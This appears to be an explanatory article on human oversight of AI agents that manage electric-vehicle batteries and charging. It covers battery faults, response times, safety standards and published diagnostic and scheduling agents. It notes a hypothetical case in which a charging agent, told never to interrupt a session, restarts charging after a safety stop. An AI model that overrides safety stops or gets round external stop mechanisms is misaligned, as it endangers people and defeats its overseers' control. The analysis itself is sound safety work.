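# Human oversight of AI agents that control vehicle and battery functions

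## Battery control and the points where a human can intervene

Human oversight of AI agents in electric vehicles means the arrangements through which people can still change what software does to a car or its battery. An AI agent here is software built on a learned model that chooses and carries out actions in sequence, observing the result of each. Such agents can diagnose a battery, set a charging current or respond to a fault. Their use on batteries has so far been mostly limited to simulations and controlled tests. Driverless taxi fleets are further along and already carry passengers, with remote staff who respond when a vehicle sends a request for help.

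Every electric car has automatic battery protection that is much simpler than any agent. Whether an agent must work within the limits of that protection or can change them largely determines how much harm the agent can do and how much a person can do about it.

### Cells, packs and the battery management system

A cell is the basic unit of a battery. It has two electrodes, an electrolyte that carries lithium ions between them, and a thin separator that keeps the electrodes from touching. One lithium-ion cell supplies only about three to four volts, so manufacturers join many of them into modules, and modules into a pack that commonly reaches several hundred volts. Heavy switches called contactors connect the pack to the rest of the car.

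The battery management system, or BMS, is the electronics and software that measure and protect the pack. It measures cell voltages, the temperature at a number of points and the current through the pack. It has no direct gauge of how full the battery is, so it estimates this "state of charge", often by adding up the current over time:

SOC(t) = SOC(0) + (1/Q) ∫ I dt

Here I is the charging current and Q is the pack's capacity. A small error in the current sensor makes the estimate less accurate with every hour, so the BMS has to correct it using other readings. The BMS also evens out the charge between cells, because small manufacturing differences would otherwise widen with repeated charging and wear some cells out early.

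The BMS can control the current either by lowering the amount it requests from the charger, down to zero, or by opening the contactors to break the circuit. Contactors typically need power to close, so a total electrical failure leaves them open and the pack disconnected. *Safety Management of Automotive Rechargeable Energy Storage Systems* (Brewer, Nasser and colleagues, 2018) analysed a generic pack for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. It identified ten BMS control actions that directly affect safety and 66 ways they could become unsafe. Many serious malfunctions left well under a second to react, which is too little time for a person to intervene.

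The same analysis found that supplying too much energy to the battery, or continuing to charge it once it is full, can lead to overheating or the release of hazardous gas. Supplying too little energy, or none, created no vehicle hazard. While a car is plugged in, it is therefore safer to stop charging by mistake than to continue by mistake. Cutting off the battery is riskier on the road because opening the contactors removes propulsion, and Brewer and colleagues list the resulting unintended deceleration among their four main hazards.

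The worst battery failure is thermal runaway, the self-accelerating heating of a cell. *Materials design for thermally improved safety in lithium-ion batteries* (Nan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two stages. In the first, at roughly 80 to 110 °C, a protective film on the negative electrode breaks down and the electrode starts to react with the electrolyte. This stage lasts from minutes to days, and the cell warms by less than 0.05 °C a minute. In the second, from about 130 °C, the separator melts and the electrodes short-circuit; above 200 °C some positive electrodes release oxygen, which feeds further reactions. The temperature can then pass 800 °C within seconds, and no practical cooling system can carry that heat away. Neighbouring cells may also go into thermal runaway. Opening the contactors stops current through the pack but does not stop reactions already under way inside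 a cell, so any human intervention has to come early. But early signs can be faint. *A Review of Failure Modes and Safety Strategies of Lithium‐Ion Batteries* describes simulations of aged cells in which the core ran so much hotter than the surface that surface sensors missed the heating.

### From the charger's offer to the battery's limit

Fast charging uses direct current, which the station feeds straight to the pack. Diaz-Londono, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Realizable Flexibility Limits in Fast and Ultra-Fast EV Charging*, set out the sequence under ISO 15118, a standard for messages between car and station:

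1. The driver plugs in, and two low-voltage signals confirm the connection and the permitted charging mode.
2. Car and station open a secure data channel.
3. The car reports the limits of its battery. The station replies with its own limits, and the two sets together bound the session.
4. Power flows. In every control cycle the BMS sends a current request, and the station applies its hardware bounds and reports the voltage and current it is delivering.
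5. At the target charge, or on another end condition, the car sends a stop message. The station ramps the current down and closes the session.

Charging power is roughly the battery voltage times the requested current, so a 400-volt pack requesting 250 amperes takes 100 kilowatts. The BMS determines the whole charging curve within the station's limits. Diaz-Londono and colleagues extracted 141 distinct charging patterns from 252 measured sessions, with peaks from 35 to 403 kilowatts, and found that a more powerful charger doesn't speed up charging once the BMS is limiting the power. Twenty-six models from the Stellantis group shared a single pattern, which the researchers attribute to a common battery platform and charging logic. An error in such shared logic, or a correction to it, would affect all 26 models at once.

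Overnight charging usually runs on alternating current, which a converter in the car turns into direct current. Here the exchange can be much thinner. The station sends a pilot signal, a square wave whose duty cycle D (the percentage of each period during which the signal is high) encodes the available current. Cherifi (2026), in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*, gives the rule:

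- I = 0.6 × D amperes, for D above 10% and up to 85%
- I = 2.5 × (D − 64) amperes, for D above 85% and up to 96%

A duty cycle of 35% thus sets a maximum of 21 amperes. *Adaptive Charging Networks* (2020) explains that the battery management system may draw less because the car cannot take more or because the battery is nearly full, and that under the J1772 standard for these chargers, the station cannot read the battery's state of charge. An operator who sees a car drawing less than the maximum may therefore be unable to tell why.

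A third limit comes from the charging network. Its central software exchanges messages with the stations through a common protocol, and IEC's *Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP)* (2024) made version 2.0.1 an international standard. In the older version 1.6, the central system sends a message that can specify power limits and start and end times for a given connector, according to Microchip's *Set Charging Profile*. The station's reply confirms whether it has set the profile but contains no information about the battery.

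Put together, the current that reaches the pack obeys

I ≤ min(I_network, I_station, I_BMS)

as long as each part works. Where an agent enters decides which of these terms it can move.

### Three entrances for an agent

The charging network is the easiest place for an agent to gain some control over a battery. An agent there sets I_network and can leave a car short of charge, but it cannot exceed the current limit set by a working BMS. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a system in which a language model passes the charging problem to a conventional solver, which allocates power within a limit for each car and a cap for the site. Cherifi, writing for a consultancy about its own design, gives agents more autonomy. They run on computers beside the chargers and carry out repairs without approval once their confidence passes a threshold.

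The manufacturer's cloud is the second way to reach the BMS. A maker that collects readings from its cars can compare one battery with thousands of others, and if it can update the BMS remotely, it can also change the BMS's settings. NHTSA's *Battery Safety Initiative* includes research on charging communications and telematics, the car's wireless data link, as paths that could give outsiders access to the BMS. An agent with permission to write to the BMS can change the limit I_BMS itself. The maker can use this access to lower the limit on a suspect battery overnight, but a wrong update can remove the last independent check on every other command.

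The third place an agent can act is in the vehicle, where it can work directly on the cell readings. In *Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent for Adaptive Fast-Charging Control*, Chan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read voltage, current, temperature and state of charge and to reply with a charging rate, a duration, stopping conditions and a short rationale. They did this in simulation, with a fixed safety filter outside the model that constrained each command. *Towards Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Battery Prognostics and Management* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a research roadmap, describes a future in which batteries themselves become agents that make decisions and respond to faults, but no such product is on the road.

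The software in these projects does quite different jobs, all of which can be called "control". *Battery management* means measuring the cells, estimating their condition and enforcing their limits. *Charging* means choosing how much current flows, and when, within those limits. *Fault response* means deciding what to do once something looks wrong: carry on, reduce the current, stop, disconnect the pack, move the car or call the fire service. A good charging agent may be useless at fault response. Cherifi's agents respond to faults in the charging equipment, so their results provide little evidence of how they would handle a failing cell.

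### A depot at night

A hypothetical depot shows how the three jobs interact. Forty driverless electric cars return by midnight and leave at seven in the morning. Each has a 60-kilowatt-hour pack and a 230-volt charger rated at 32 amperes. Charging all forty at full current would draw 294 kilowatts, but the site's connection allows only 200. An agent in the network software divides the power among the cars and updates each car's current every five minutes. An equal share is 21 amperes, or 4.8 kilowatts, which would add about 34 kilowatt-hours to each car in seven hours. Because the pilot signal carries so little information, the agent also receives BMS readings through the manufacturer's cloud. One supervisor is on duty, and a battery engineer is on call.

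At ten past two, the voltage of one cell in car 17 begins to lag behind that of its neighbours, and the nearest temperature sensor reads three degrees above the rest. Neither reading has triggered a safety limit. The car is charging at a C-rate of only 0.08C, where 1C would fill the battery in an hour. Nan and colleagues note that cells dissipate their heat without active cooling below 1C, so ordinary charging heat is unlikely to explain the higher temperature. A faulty sensor or a small short circuit inside the cell could produce these readings.

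The agent can keep charging, lower the current or stop. It can also have the car drive itself away from the other 39 cars. This would protect them if the cell is failing, but it would require closing the contactors again and drawing power from the suspect pack. The charging schedule does not determine which option is right.

The closest published parallel is a bus depot study, *When Agents Meet Electric Bus Fleet Operations* (Manzolli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which tested three supervisory agents working with a conventional optimizer. One agent watched for disturbances and triggered a new plan, another set prices for power bought and sold, and the third judged whether the resulting schedule was acceptable. The optimizer enforced the battery and charger limits throughout. The disturbances were late buses, unexpected energy use and price shocks. None involved a faulty battery cell, so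 the study is relevant to charging but doesn't show how such agents would respond to faults.

### Five places for a human

A person can enter the depot's night at five places:

| Place | When the person acts | In the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Before the agent runs | The engineer fixes a maximum current and a temperature at which charging must stop |
| Approving an action | After the agent proposes it and before it takes effect | Car 17 resumes charging only if the supervisor confirms |
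| Monitoring with power to intervene | While the agent acts | The supervisor watches forty charging curves and can stop any of them |
| Answering when asked | When the agent hands over a decision | The agent stops charging car 17 and asks whether to move it |
| Reviewing afterwards | Once the action is over | The engineer reads the night's record the next day |

Engineers often call approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop". In escalation, the agent hands a decision to a person. The supervisor sees both approval and escalation as a question on a screen, but they fail differently. Approval depends on a list written in advance. If "resume charging after a temperature warning" is on the list, the agent waits every time. Escalation works only if the agent, or a rule beside it, recognises that something is wrong. If the software treats the odd cell in car 17 as noise, nobody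 receives a question. The supervisor could still catch it through monitoring, but only by noticing one slightly unusual line among forty without an alarm.

People can limit what an agent does through the wording of its instructions as well as through numerical limits. Manzolli and colleagues found that their pricing agent behaved differently when they changed this wording, so whoever writes the instructions is already exercising oversight, even if they don't realize it.

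*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build general agent software, identifies only three common patterns of human oversight: approval before execution, review after execution, and triggers that halt the agent and request human input when a risk signal appears. These correspond to approving, reviewing and answering when asked. The review treats limits separately, as permissions and policies. It discusses logs and traces but does not list continuous human watching as a separate pattern.

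Review changes most in the move from software to batteries. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the system commits to it or continues. A programmer can discard a bad draft of code, but an hour of charging can't be undone. Overcharging can deposit metallic lithium inside a cell, where it may later pierce the separator. A check between two five-minute steps could still help car 17, while a review the next morning can help only the cars that charge the following night.

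The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, covers more of the five places. Its companion report on agents makes human oversight one of ten principles and calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. It lists approval checkpoints, monitoring, batch review and oversight with the help of other AI. It also assumes that people cannot approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions. At the depot, for example, forty cars with twelve revisions an hour each require 480 current settings an hour, or one every seven and a half seconds, and a supervisor who had to confirm them all would soon approve them without looking.

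Cherifi similarly argues that staff alone cannot handle the 500 charger faults a day in a 10,000-station network without unacceptable delay or cost. The argument about delay is stronger than the one about cost. Assuming fifteen minutes per fault, the work would take 125 hours a day, or about sixteen shifts, which is expensive but plausible for a network of that size.

The asymmetry that Brewer and colleagues found suggests a way to match oversight to risk at the depot. The agent could lower or stop a current on its own, even if that means a car isn't ready at seven, but it would wait for a person before restarting a suspect battery. Under a separate principle in the Singapore report, stop mechanisms should sit outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. A contactor circuit satisfies this principle if the agent cannot write to the BMS.

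The report would also let operators require fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for sharing out power, because operators can check thousands of the agent's decisions every night. But a depot could run for years without a failing cell, so a long clean record would be evidence that the agent is good at dividing 200 kilowatts among forty cars, and almost no evidence of how it would handle a failing cell.

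## The time each fault leaves for a human

A person can keep a battery fault from doing harm only if the whole response finishes before the fault becomes dangerous. Four intervals have to fit into the time available:

t_detection + t_transmission + t_human + t_execution < t_hazard

Detection is the time from the start of the fault until software recognises it. Transmission is the time the alert takes to reach a person, including any wait in a queue. The human term is the time the person takes to notice the alert, understand it and choose a response. Execution is the time the car or charger needs to act on that response. The right-hand side is the time from the start of the fault to the harmful event. Battery researchers usually report lead time instead, which is the interval between a valid warning and the start of thermal runaway. Lead time excludes detection, so only the other three terms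 have to fit inside it.

When an odd reading appears, nobody knows how much time the fault leaves for a person to act. The same reading may come from a fault that takes a week to become dangerous or from one that takes ten minutes, so a planner should compare a slow human response with a fast fault. Comparing average times would hide the cases in which the person acts too late.

### The depot in minutes

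If the agent receives car 17's cell readings every five minutes and raises an alert after two abnormal readings in a row, detection takes up to ten minutes, because the fault may begin just after a reading. The alert reaches the supervisor in ten seconds. The supervisor needs one minute to notice it and four to look at the cell data and decide. Calling the battery engineer adds ten minutes. A stop command takes five seconds, while driving the car to an empty corner of the yard takes four minutes.

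| Step | Supervisor stops the charge | Supervisor calls the engineer, then stops the charge | Supervisor calls the engineer, then moves the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Transmission | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Human | 5 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Execution | 5 s | 5 s | 4 min |
| Total | 15 min 15 s | 25 min 15 s | 29 min 10 s |

If the cell would take a day to go into thermal runaway, all three responses are in time. If it would take twenty minutes, only the supervisor acting alone is in time, and stopping the current may still not help if the short circuit is inside the cell.

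Detection is the largest item in the first column. With readings every ten seconds, the same two-reading rule would take 20 seconds and the total would fall to 5 minutes 35 seconds. Training the supervisor would save less, because even an instant decision would only reduce the total to 10 minutes 15 seconds.

An agent that is allowed to stop the current on its own does so after 10 minutes 5 seconds, a total that includes no time for a human to respond. If the agent is wrong to stop it, an hour's pause leaves the car 4.8 kilowatt-hours short.

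### Faults from under a second to several months

An external short circuit, in which metal or a damaged cable joins the pack's two terminals outside the cells, leaves no time for a person to intervene. A 400-volt pack discharging through a total resistance of 0.1 ohm would deliver 4,000 amperes, sixteen times the current of a 100-kilowatt fast charge. The time available falls within the sub-second limits that Brewer and colleagues found for many serious malfunctions. In its technical report on the functional safety of vehicle batteries, ISO (2023) assigns the task of interrupting the current to an electrically controlled fuse in the high-voltage junction, which leaves people to choose the fuse beforehand and inspect the damage afterwards.

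With overcharging, the time depends on the current. AVL's *Acting upon regulation GB38031-2025* (2025), an engineering firm's guide to China's new battery standard, describes a test in which cells charge from 20% to 80% within 15 minutes, an average of at least 2.4C. At 2.4C, a charger that failed to taper or stop would push a full battery 10% past its capacity in two and a half minutes. At the depot's 0.08C the same excess would take 75 minutes. (The 10% is only for comparison, since the harmful margin differs between cells.)

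The supervisor may have those 75 minutes and still see nothing wrong. A hazard table from NHTSA links an underestimated state of charge to overheating and gas venting, but lists no hazard for an overestimate. A BMS that underestimates the charge keeps requesting current after the battery is full. If the supervisor's screen shows the same estimate, the battery will appear to have room for more charge.

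A cooling failure usually leaves a human minutes to respond. Suppose the depot's 60-kilowatt-hour pack contains 350 kilograms of cells, and each kilogram absorbs about one kilojoule per degree. Charging at 2.4C takes 144 kilowatts. If 5% of that becomes heat, the cells receive 7.2 kilowatts and, with no cooling, warm by about 1.2 °C a minute. Starting from 40 °C, they would take around half an hour to reach 80 °C, where the first stage of thermal runaway can begin. A 15-minute charge would end well before that. Resistive heating is proportional to the square of the current, so overnight charging at 0.08C produces 1/900 as much heat, and a failed cooling pump hardly matters. These figures are averages for the pack, however, and a blocked coolant channel could heat one group of cells much faster.

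Internal short circuits are the hardest to place because the time they leave can range from hours to seconds. In the slow first stage that Nan and colleagues describe, a cell warms by less than 0.05 °C a minute. At that rate it would need almost 17 hours to get from 80 to 130 °C. *Regime-Aware Physics-Guided Early Warning of Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway* (Ullah, Zamir and Khan, 2026) defines runaway as starting when the cell's surface reaches 150 °C or warms by 3 °C a second, which is 3,600 times the earlier rate. Mechanical damage can shorten the slow stage drastically. Across 30 abuse tests, the paper's system gave its warnings an average of 15.6 seconds before onset. The depot supervisor needs about twenty times as long to read an alert and stop the charge.

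Slow degradation leaves a person weeks or months to act. ISO gives the example of repeated charging below freezing, which deposits metallic lithium in some lithium-ion cells and eventually causes a short circuit. Each cold night of charging adds a little damage, and a person could still step in before the next one to prevent more. ISO also warns that a battery's safe thresholds can shift as it ages, so that the BMS monitors it less well or even incorrectly. The engineer therefore has plenty of time but may need to compare months of records, because one night's data would not show the problem.

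Loss of drive power has a different timescale because the danger comes from traffic. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres every second. Brewer and colleagues expect the low-voltage battery to keep a car's safety functions running after the high-voltage supply fails, but a purely electric car then has no source of propulsion. A driver in the seat can still steer towards the hard shoulder. By the time a remote supervisor has opened the alert, the car will have slowed or stopped in whatever lane it was in.

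### Runaway in one cell and its spread through the pack

In a battery fire, "time to hazard" can mean the time until one cell goes into thermal runaway or the time until the runaway spreads to other cells, and the difference may be hours. China's standard, *GB 38031-2025 Electric vehicles traction battery safety requirements* (2025, English text from Code of China), distinguishes the two events and calls the spread from cell to cell "thermal propagation". A supervisor who has missed the chance to save the first cell may still have time to protect people and the neighbouring cars.

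For the period before runaway, Brewer and colleagues mark three temperatures whose values depend on the design of the pack:

- Above T_onset, a cell can heat itself. Removing the electrical load may no longer be enough, but cooling can still bring the temperature down.
- Around T_a, the self-heating threatens to exceed what the cooling system can remove, and a thermal event becomes probable.
- At T_r, runaway has begun and further damage is unavoidable.

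The right instruction changes along this scale. Below T_onset, "stop charging" may solve the problem. Between T_onset and T_a, the cooling has to keep running, and opening the contactors could switch it off in a car whose cooling compressor draws its power from the pack. A supervisor with only a stop button might therefore act quickly and still do the wrong thing. Above T_a, the sensible priority is to get people out of the car and other cars away from it, and to call the fire service.

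### What ISO 26262 assumes about people

Carmakers already have a formal way to assess whether a person could avert the harm. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car must detect the fault and react automatically within that interval, so the requirement is like the inequality above without the human and transmission terms. Brewer and colleagues propose that the car record how long it actually took to reach a safe state, so that engineers could compare this with the planned interval.

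The standard brings people in through a rating called controllability, the ability of those involved to avoid a specific harm by reacting in time. As Brewer and colleagues set them out, the classes are:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general |
| C1 | At least 99% of drivers or other traffic participants can usually avoid the harm |
| C2 | At least 90% can usually avoid it |
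| C3 | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid it |

Analysts combine this class with the severity of the injury and with exposure, the share of operating time in which the situation arises. This gives an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements. Charging fills far more than 10% of a depot car's operating time, which puts it in the highest exposure class. If a fault during charging could kill someone, a C3 rating leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. Assuming that nearly everyone can avert the harm, as C1 does, therefore lowers the requirement by two levels from C3. An analyst who overrates people's reactions ends up with weaker automatic protection against the faults that people will fail to handle.

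This scheme fits the depot badly. The percentages refer to drivers and other traffic participants, not to one supervisor responsible for forty cars. Until someone has measured how often such a supervisor succeeds, C3 is the cautious rating. The severity scale also counts only injuries, so a fire that destroyed forty empty cars but hurt nobody would rate S0 and receive no integrity level. An operator who cares about the cars, or about the firefighters called to the fire, needs a stricter target than the standard sets.

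### Five minutes to leave the car

Battery rules set a minimum warning time for occupants. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rulemaking, tracks the revision of UN Global Technical Regulation No. 20, which covers electric vehicle safety. Under a European Commission draft from March 2026, if a single cell went into thermal runaway, the vehicle would have to warn occupants at least five minutes before fire, explosion or smoke created a hazard in the passenger compartment. Manufacturers could comply by passing a physical test, using any of five permitted methods to start the runaway, or by documenting the risks and the measures against them. A later version keeps both options and went on the agenda for the 16–20 November 2026 meeting of the UN's vehicle-regulation forum.

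A global technical regulation takes effect through the national law of the countries that adopt it. UN Regulation No. 100, which governs the approval of electric vehicles in many countries, applies more directly. The forum has already adopted new requirements on thermal propagation for it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R100* (2024).

China has gone further by tightening its battery safety standard, as Leggett (2026) reported in *China introduces new safety regulations for EVs*. The previous standard required a warning and a five-minute delay before fire or explosion, according to EE Power. According to AVL's summary, GB 38031-2025 allows no fire or explosion during at least two hours of observation after testers trigger thermal runaway, and every monitoring point must be at 60 °C or below. The alarm must come within five minutes of runaway, and no visible smoke may enter the cabin in the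 five minutes before or after the alarm. The new standard has applied to new vehicle types since 1 July 2026 and will cover existing ones from 1 July 2027.

In the Commission's draft, the five-minute period runs from the warning to the hazard. A car that barely met the Chinese rule could sound its alarm five minutes after runaway began and keep the cabin free of smoke for another five minutes. In both cases, people would have about five minutes after the warning.

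Five minutes is reasonable for getting out of a car, because the occupants don't have to diagnose anything, but it is very little for a remote supervisor. Under the depot's assumptions, ten seconds of transmission and five minutes of reading and deciding would use up the entire warning before anyone had acted. It would be better to set the response in advance, so that on a runaway alarm the system calls the fire service and tells everyone nearby to leave. The supervisor would then work out which cars to move. The two hours without fire that China now requires are more useful for those later decisions than the five-minute alarm.

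An alarm meant for occupants is also of little use in an empty car. A driverless fleet needs a separate link that sends the alarm to the depot, including while the car is parked or charging. In June 2026 the European Commission, France and Japan proposed a change to the status report on the revision of UN Global Technical Regulation No. 20. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the change would clarify an expanded scope of electrical and battery protection that includes thermal propagation while a car is parked or charging.

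### Ten seconds to take the wheel

For driving, the clearest legal time allowance is in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without continuous input from the driver, at up to 130 km/h. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the treaty records of the United Nations. When the system needs the driver back, the sequence is:

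1. The system issues a transition demand, a request to take over, and keeps driving.
2. Within four seconds it escalates the request.
3. If the driver has not responded, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill. This may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the request.

At 130 km/h the car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the most the system should normally aim for in this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. If the driver does not respond to the request, the car therefore takes at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre to stop.

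The regulation can give the driver ten seconds to respond because the software keeps driving. When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of a motorway, it must request a takeover early enough to leave time for both the driver's ten seconds and an automatic stop before the event. The depot can use the same idea by stopping the current before it asks the supervisor anything, provided that stopping the current slows the fault.

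The regulation makes an exception for severe failures and gives loss of power supply as an example. In these cases, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. The system should still try to hand over safely, but the driver is not guaranteed ten seconds if a battery fault removes propulsion.

The allowance also depends on someone being ready to drive. The system has to check that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and it must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a head movement, in the last 30 seconds. These checks don't show whether a remote supervisor is ready, and that person may be dealing with another car. A robotaxi with no driver therefore has to reach a safe stop by itself, whether or not a person answers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists further amendments that governments and industry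 proposed in 2025, including proposals to apply the regulation to vehicles with automated driving systems. Separate UN rules for fully autonomous vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026, take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

### How much an operator's response can count for

Chemical plants have relied on people answering alarms for decades, and their engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how much this reduces risk. They estimate how often a dangerous fault will start and multiply this by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when needed. An operator's response to an alarm can count as a safeguard if the alarm doesn't depend on the equipment that caused the fault, the required action is simple and written down, and a trained person is present with enough time to carry it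 out.

A common rule of thumb is to allow at least ten minutes between the alarm and the point when action would be too late if the operator can act from the control room, and longer if someone has to walk to the equipment. Even with that much time, analysts usually assume that the response fails one time in ten. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, similarly limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for a safeguard within the ordinary control system to a factor of ten.

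This gives the depot supervisor a modest role. Suppose a dangerous cell fault occurs once in ten years and the operator will accept one resulting fire in 10,000 years. The safeguards together have to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. The supervisor can provide a factor of ten, so automatic protection and the design of the pack have to provide the remaining factor of 100. A second supervisor watching the same screen doesn't add another factor of ten, since a faulty sensor would mislead both.

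The ten-minute minimum also applies to the earlier cases. If car 17's cell would go into thermal runaway twenty minutes after the fault began, the ten-minute detection delay would leave the supervisor exactly ten minutes, which just meets the minimum. Calling the engineer would use up all of that time. A five-minute runaway warning is too short for any response that needs a control-room decision to be credited, although the warning may still save the people in the car.

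Process engineers normally allow a trained operator one failure in ten, which matches the 90% boundary of class C2 in ISO 26262. Class C1 assumes at least 99% success, or at most one failure in a hundred. That assumption can be justified when the response is an everyday skill such as braking, but it would be hard to justify for interpreting a three-degree difference between temperature sensors at two in the morning.

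### Time and reversibility by function

Speed matters less when a person can undo the action. It also matters less for restarting a suspect battery, because the only deadline for a disconnected car is the morning's timetable. The table applies the time inequality to the main functions, and its charging and cooling times come from the depot calculations above.

| Function | Time available | Reversibility | Human places that remain possible |
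|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting an external short circuit | Under a second | Power can return after inspection and repair | Setting limits; reviewing |
| Stopping an overcharge at a fast charger | A few minutes at most | The stop is reversible; cell damage is not | Setting limits; reviewing. Monitoring only as a backup |
| Dividing current among cars overnight | Minutes to hours | Mostly reversible; a car may leave short of charge | All five, with approval of the night's plan instead of each setting |
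| Responding to a cooling failure during fast charging | Minutes, less for a local hot spot | Reducing the current is reversible | Setting limits; monitoring; answering; reviewing |
| Responding to a suspected internal short circuit | Seconds after mechanical damage; otherwise minutes to days | Stopping is reversible; runaway is not | Setting limits and reviewing always; monitoring and answering only if the fault is slow |
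| Restarting a suspect battery | No safety deadline while it stays disconnected | Possibly irreversible | All five, with approval before the restart |
| Protecting people after runaway in one cell | About five minutes from the warning under current and proposed rules | Evacuation is reversible; injury is not | Setting the response in advance; reviewing. Occupants can act on the alarm |
| Protecting neighbouring cars after runaway | At least two hours without fire in packs that meet China's new rule; possibly minutes in older ones | Moving cars is reversible; fire damage is not | Setting limits; monitoring; answering; reviewing. Approval only where the pack leaves enough time |
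| Handling loss of drive power at speed | Seconds, with no guaranteed takeover period | A stop is reversible; a collision is not | Setting limits; reviewing. A driver in the seat may still steer |
| Adjusting charging limits as a battery ages | Weeks to months | The setting is reversible; the ageing is not | All five |

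## AI agents on batteries and the fixed limits on their commands

A person can change the outcome of the fastest battery faults only by setting limits before the fault begins. Software between the agent and the battery has to enforce those limits, and the agent must not be able to override it. How much the limits matter depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Some published battery agents only write advice for a technician, others choose when a car charges, and a few choose the current.

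### Agents that diagnose and advise

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BatteryAgent*, describe an agent that diagnoses a car battery from its charging data:

1. Software reduces each charge to ten features, such as the largest temperature difference across the pack and how closely the cell voltages move together.
2. A conventional classifier made of many small decision trees labels the charge normal or abnormal.
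3. A method called SHAP calculates how much each feature contributed to that label.
4. A language model receives these contributions and a list of known fault mechanisms, and writes a report with a likely cause and maintenance advice.

The researchers tested the system on recorded data from 347 cars, 55 of them with confirmed battery faults. In a smaller test with 100 abnormal and 100 normal samples, the full system missed one abnormal sample and raised no false alarms. The classifier alone missed 49. Two general language models, Gemini and DeepSeek, missed 29% and 44% when they worked without the system's features and fault knowledge, so neither the classifier nor a language model did well alone. The test accepted "warning" as a valid answer between normal and abnormal, which may inflate the results of a system that often gives that answer.

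*VBFDD-Agent for Electric Vehicle Battery Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Chan, Chen and Pan, 2026) describes software that turns each set of readings into a short written description, finds similar descriptions among past cases, and predicts the active alarms by a weighted vote of those cases. A language model then combines the prediction with passages from maintenance manuals and recommends what to do. The data came from ten cars over about six months. Three battery experts scored the advice in three example cases, and the average scores ranged from 89 to 95 out of 100.

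The case with the highest score involved a nearly empty battery whose cell voltages were 84 millivolts apart, a possible sign of a weak cell. The first recommended action was to charge the battery immediately to above 20%, and the second was to scan it for weak cells. A technician can reverse that order, but a program that carried out the list as written would charge the suspect battery first. An agent that only gives advice therefore gains control over the battery as soon as someone connects its output to a charger. According to the paper, rare, unseen or safety-critical faults may still need an expert to verify them.

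*LiBrain* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent already in daily use in a commercial e-bike battery-swap network that processes about a million alarms a year. Support staff ask the system about an alarm, then either act on its answer or pass the case to a technical expert. Li and colleagues report an adoption rate of 95.37% on past alarm cases, meaning that staff resolved 103 of 108 cases with the system's guidance and without escalating them. This rate measures how much expert time the system saves. It is weaker evidence of safety, because a wrong answer that staff accept may also count as a success.

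LiBrain has more authority than this workflow suggests, because it dismisses an alarm when it assesses the battery as free of risk. That assessment relies partly on a model that detected only 60.6% of internal short circuits in testing, although the system's other detectors might still flag the same battery. The surrounding cloud software can also order a battery's BMS to stop charging. A mistaken dismissal is more dangerous than a mistaken stop, and limits on current or voltage can't prevent it, because dismissing an alarm doesn't send a command to the battery.

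Carmakers have funded and co-written some of this research. A joint fund of Tsinghua University and Toyota supported BatteryAgent, and an engineer at Stellantis co-wrote *Merging Large Language Models and Battery Physics* (Pareek, Masoudi and Dey, 2026), which covers driving advice. BatteryAgent used recorded data and the Stellantis paper used simulation, so neither shows how an agent behaves in a customer's car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) review the wider field in *Large Models for Battery Prognostics and Health Management*. Most of the projects they reviewed ran at laboratory scale on powerful servers, with little evidence that the models could run on the small computers inside vehicles.

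### Agents that choose when to charge

A scheduling agent decides when a battery charges and how much power it gets. Liu and colleagues give the example of LLM-BAS, which uses two agents to weigh a battery's condition against electricity prices and the user's preferences. It is designed for energy systems in buildings, so it is at most an analogy for agents in cars.

Agents that schedule car charging differ in how they handle missing information. The scheduler in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* asks the user when a request lacks a necessary detail, and a separate checker examines the solver's schedule before the language model explains it. The charging agent in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) looks for the cheapest time to start and assumes a six-hour session if nobody has specified one. A wrong assumption costs the owner money or leaves the car short of charge.

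Another line in the same agent's instructions matters more for safety: "Once charging starts, it should not be interrupted." This rule keeps the price calculation simple because the agent only has to compare blocks of consecutive hours. The BMS can still cut the current, but an agent with permission to restart the session could treat that cut as an unwanted interruption and undo a safety stop while following its instructions exactly. Whoever writes a scheduling rule therefore has to say that safety stops override it.

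Schedulers also differ in whether their limits are absolute. The smart-grid scheduler's solver treats the site's power cap as absolute. *Optimizing Electric Vehicles Charging using Large Language Models and Graph Neural Networks* (2025) tests a learned model on 50 charging stations and judges it by how well it balances user satisfaction, cost and violations of the grid's power limits. A simple comparison method satisfied every user but produced violations of more than 3,400 kilowatts. The learned model balanced the three goals much better, but it still trades its power limit against the other two. That may be tolerable for a site's electricity contract but not for a cell's maximum voltage.

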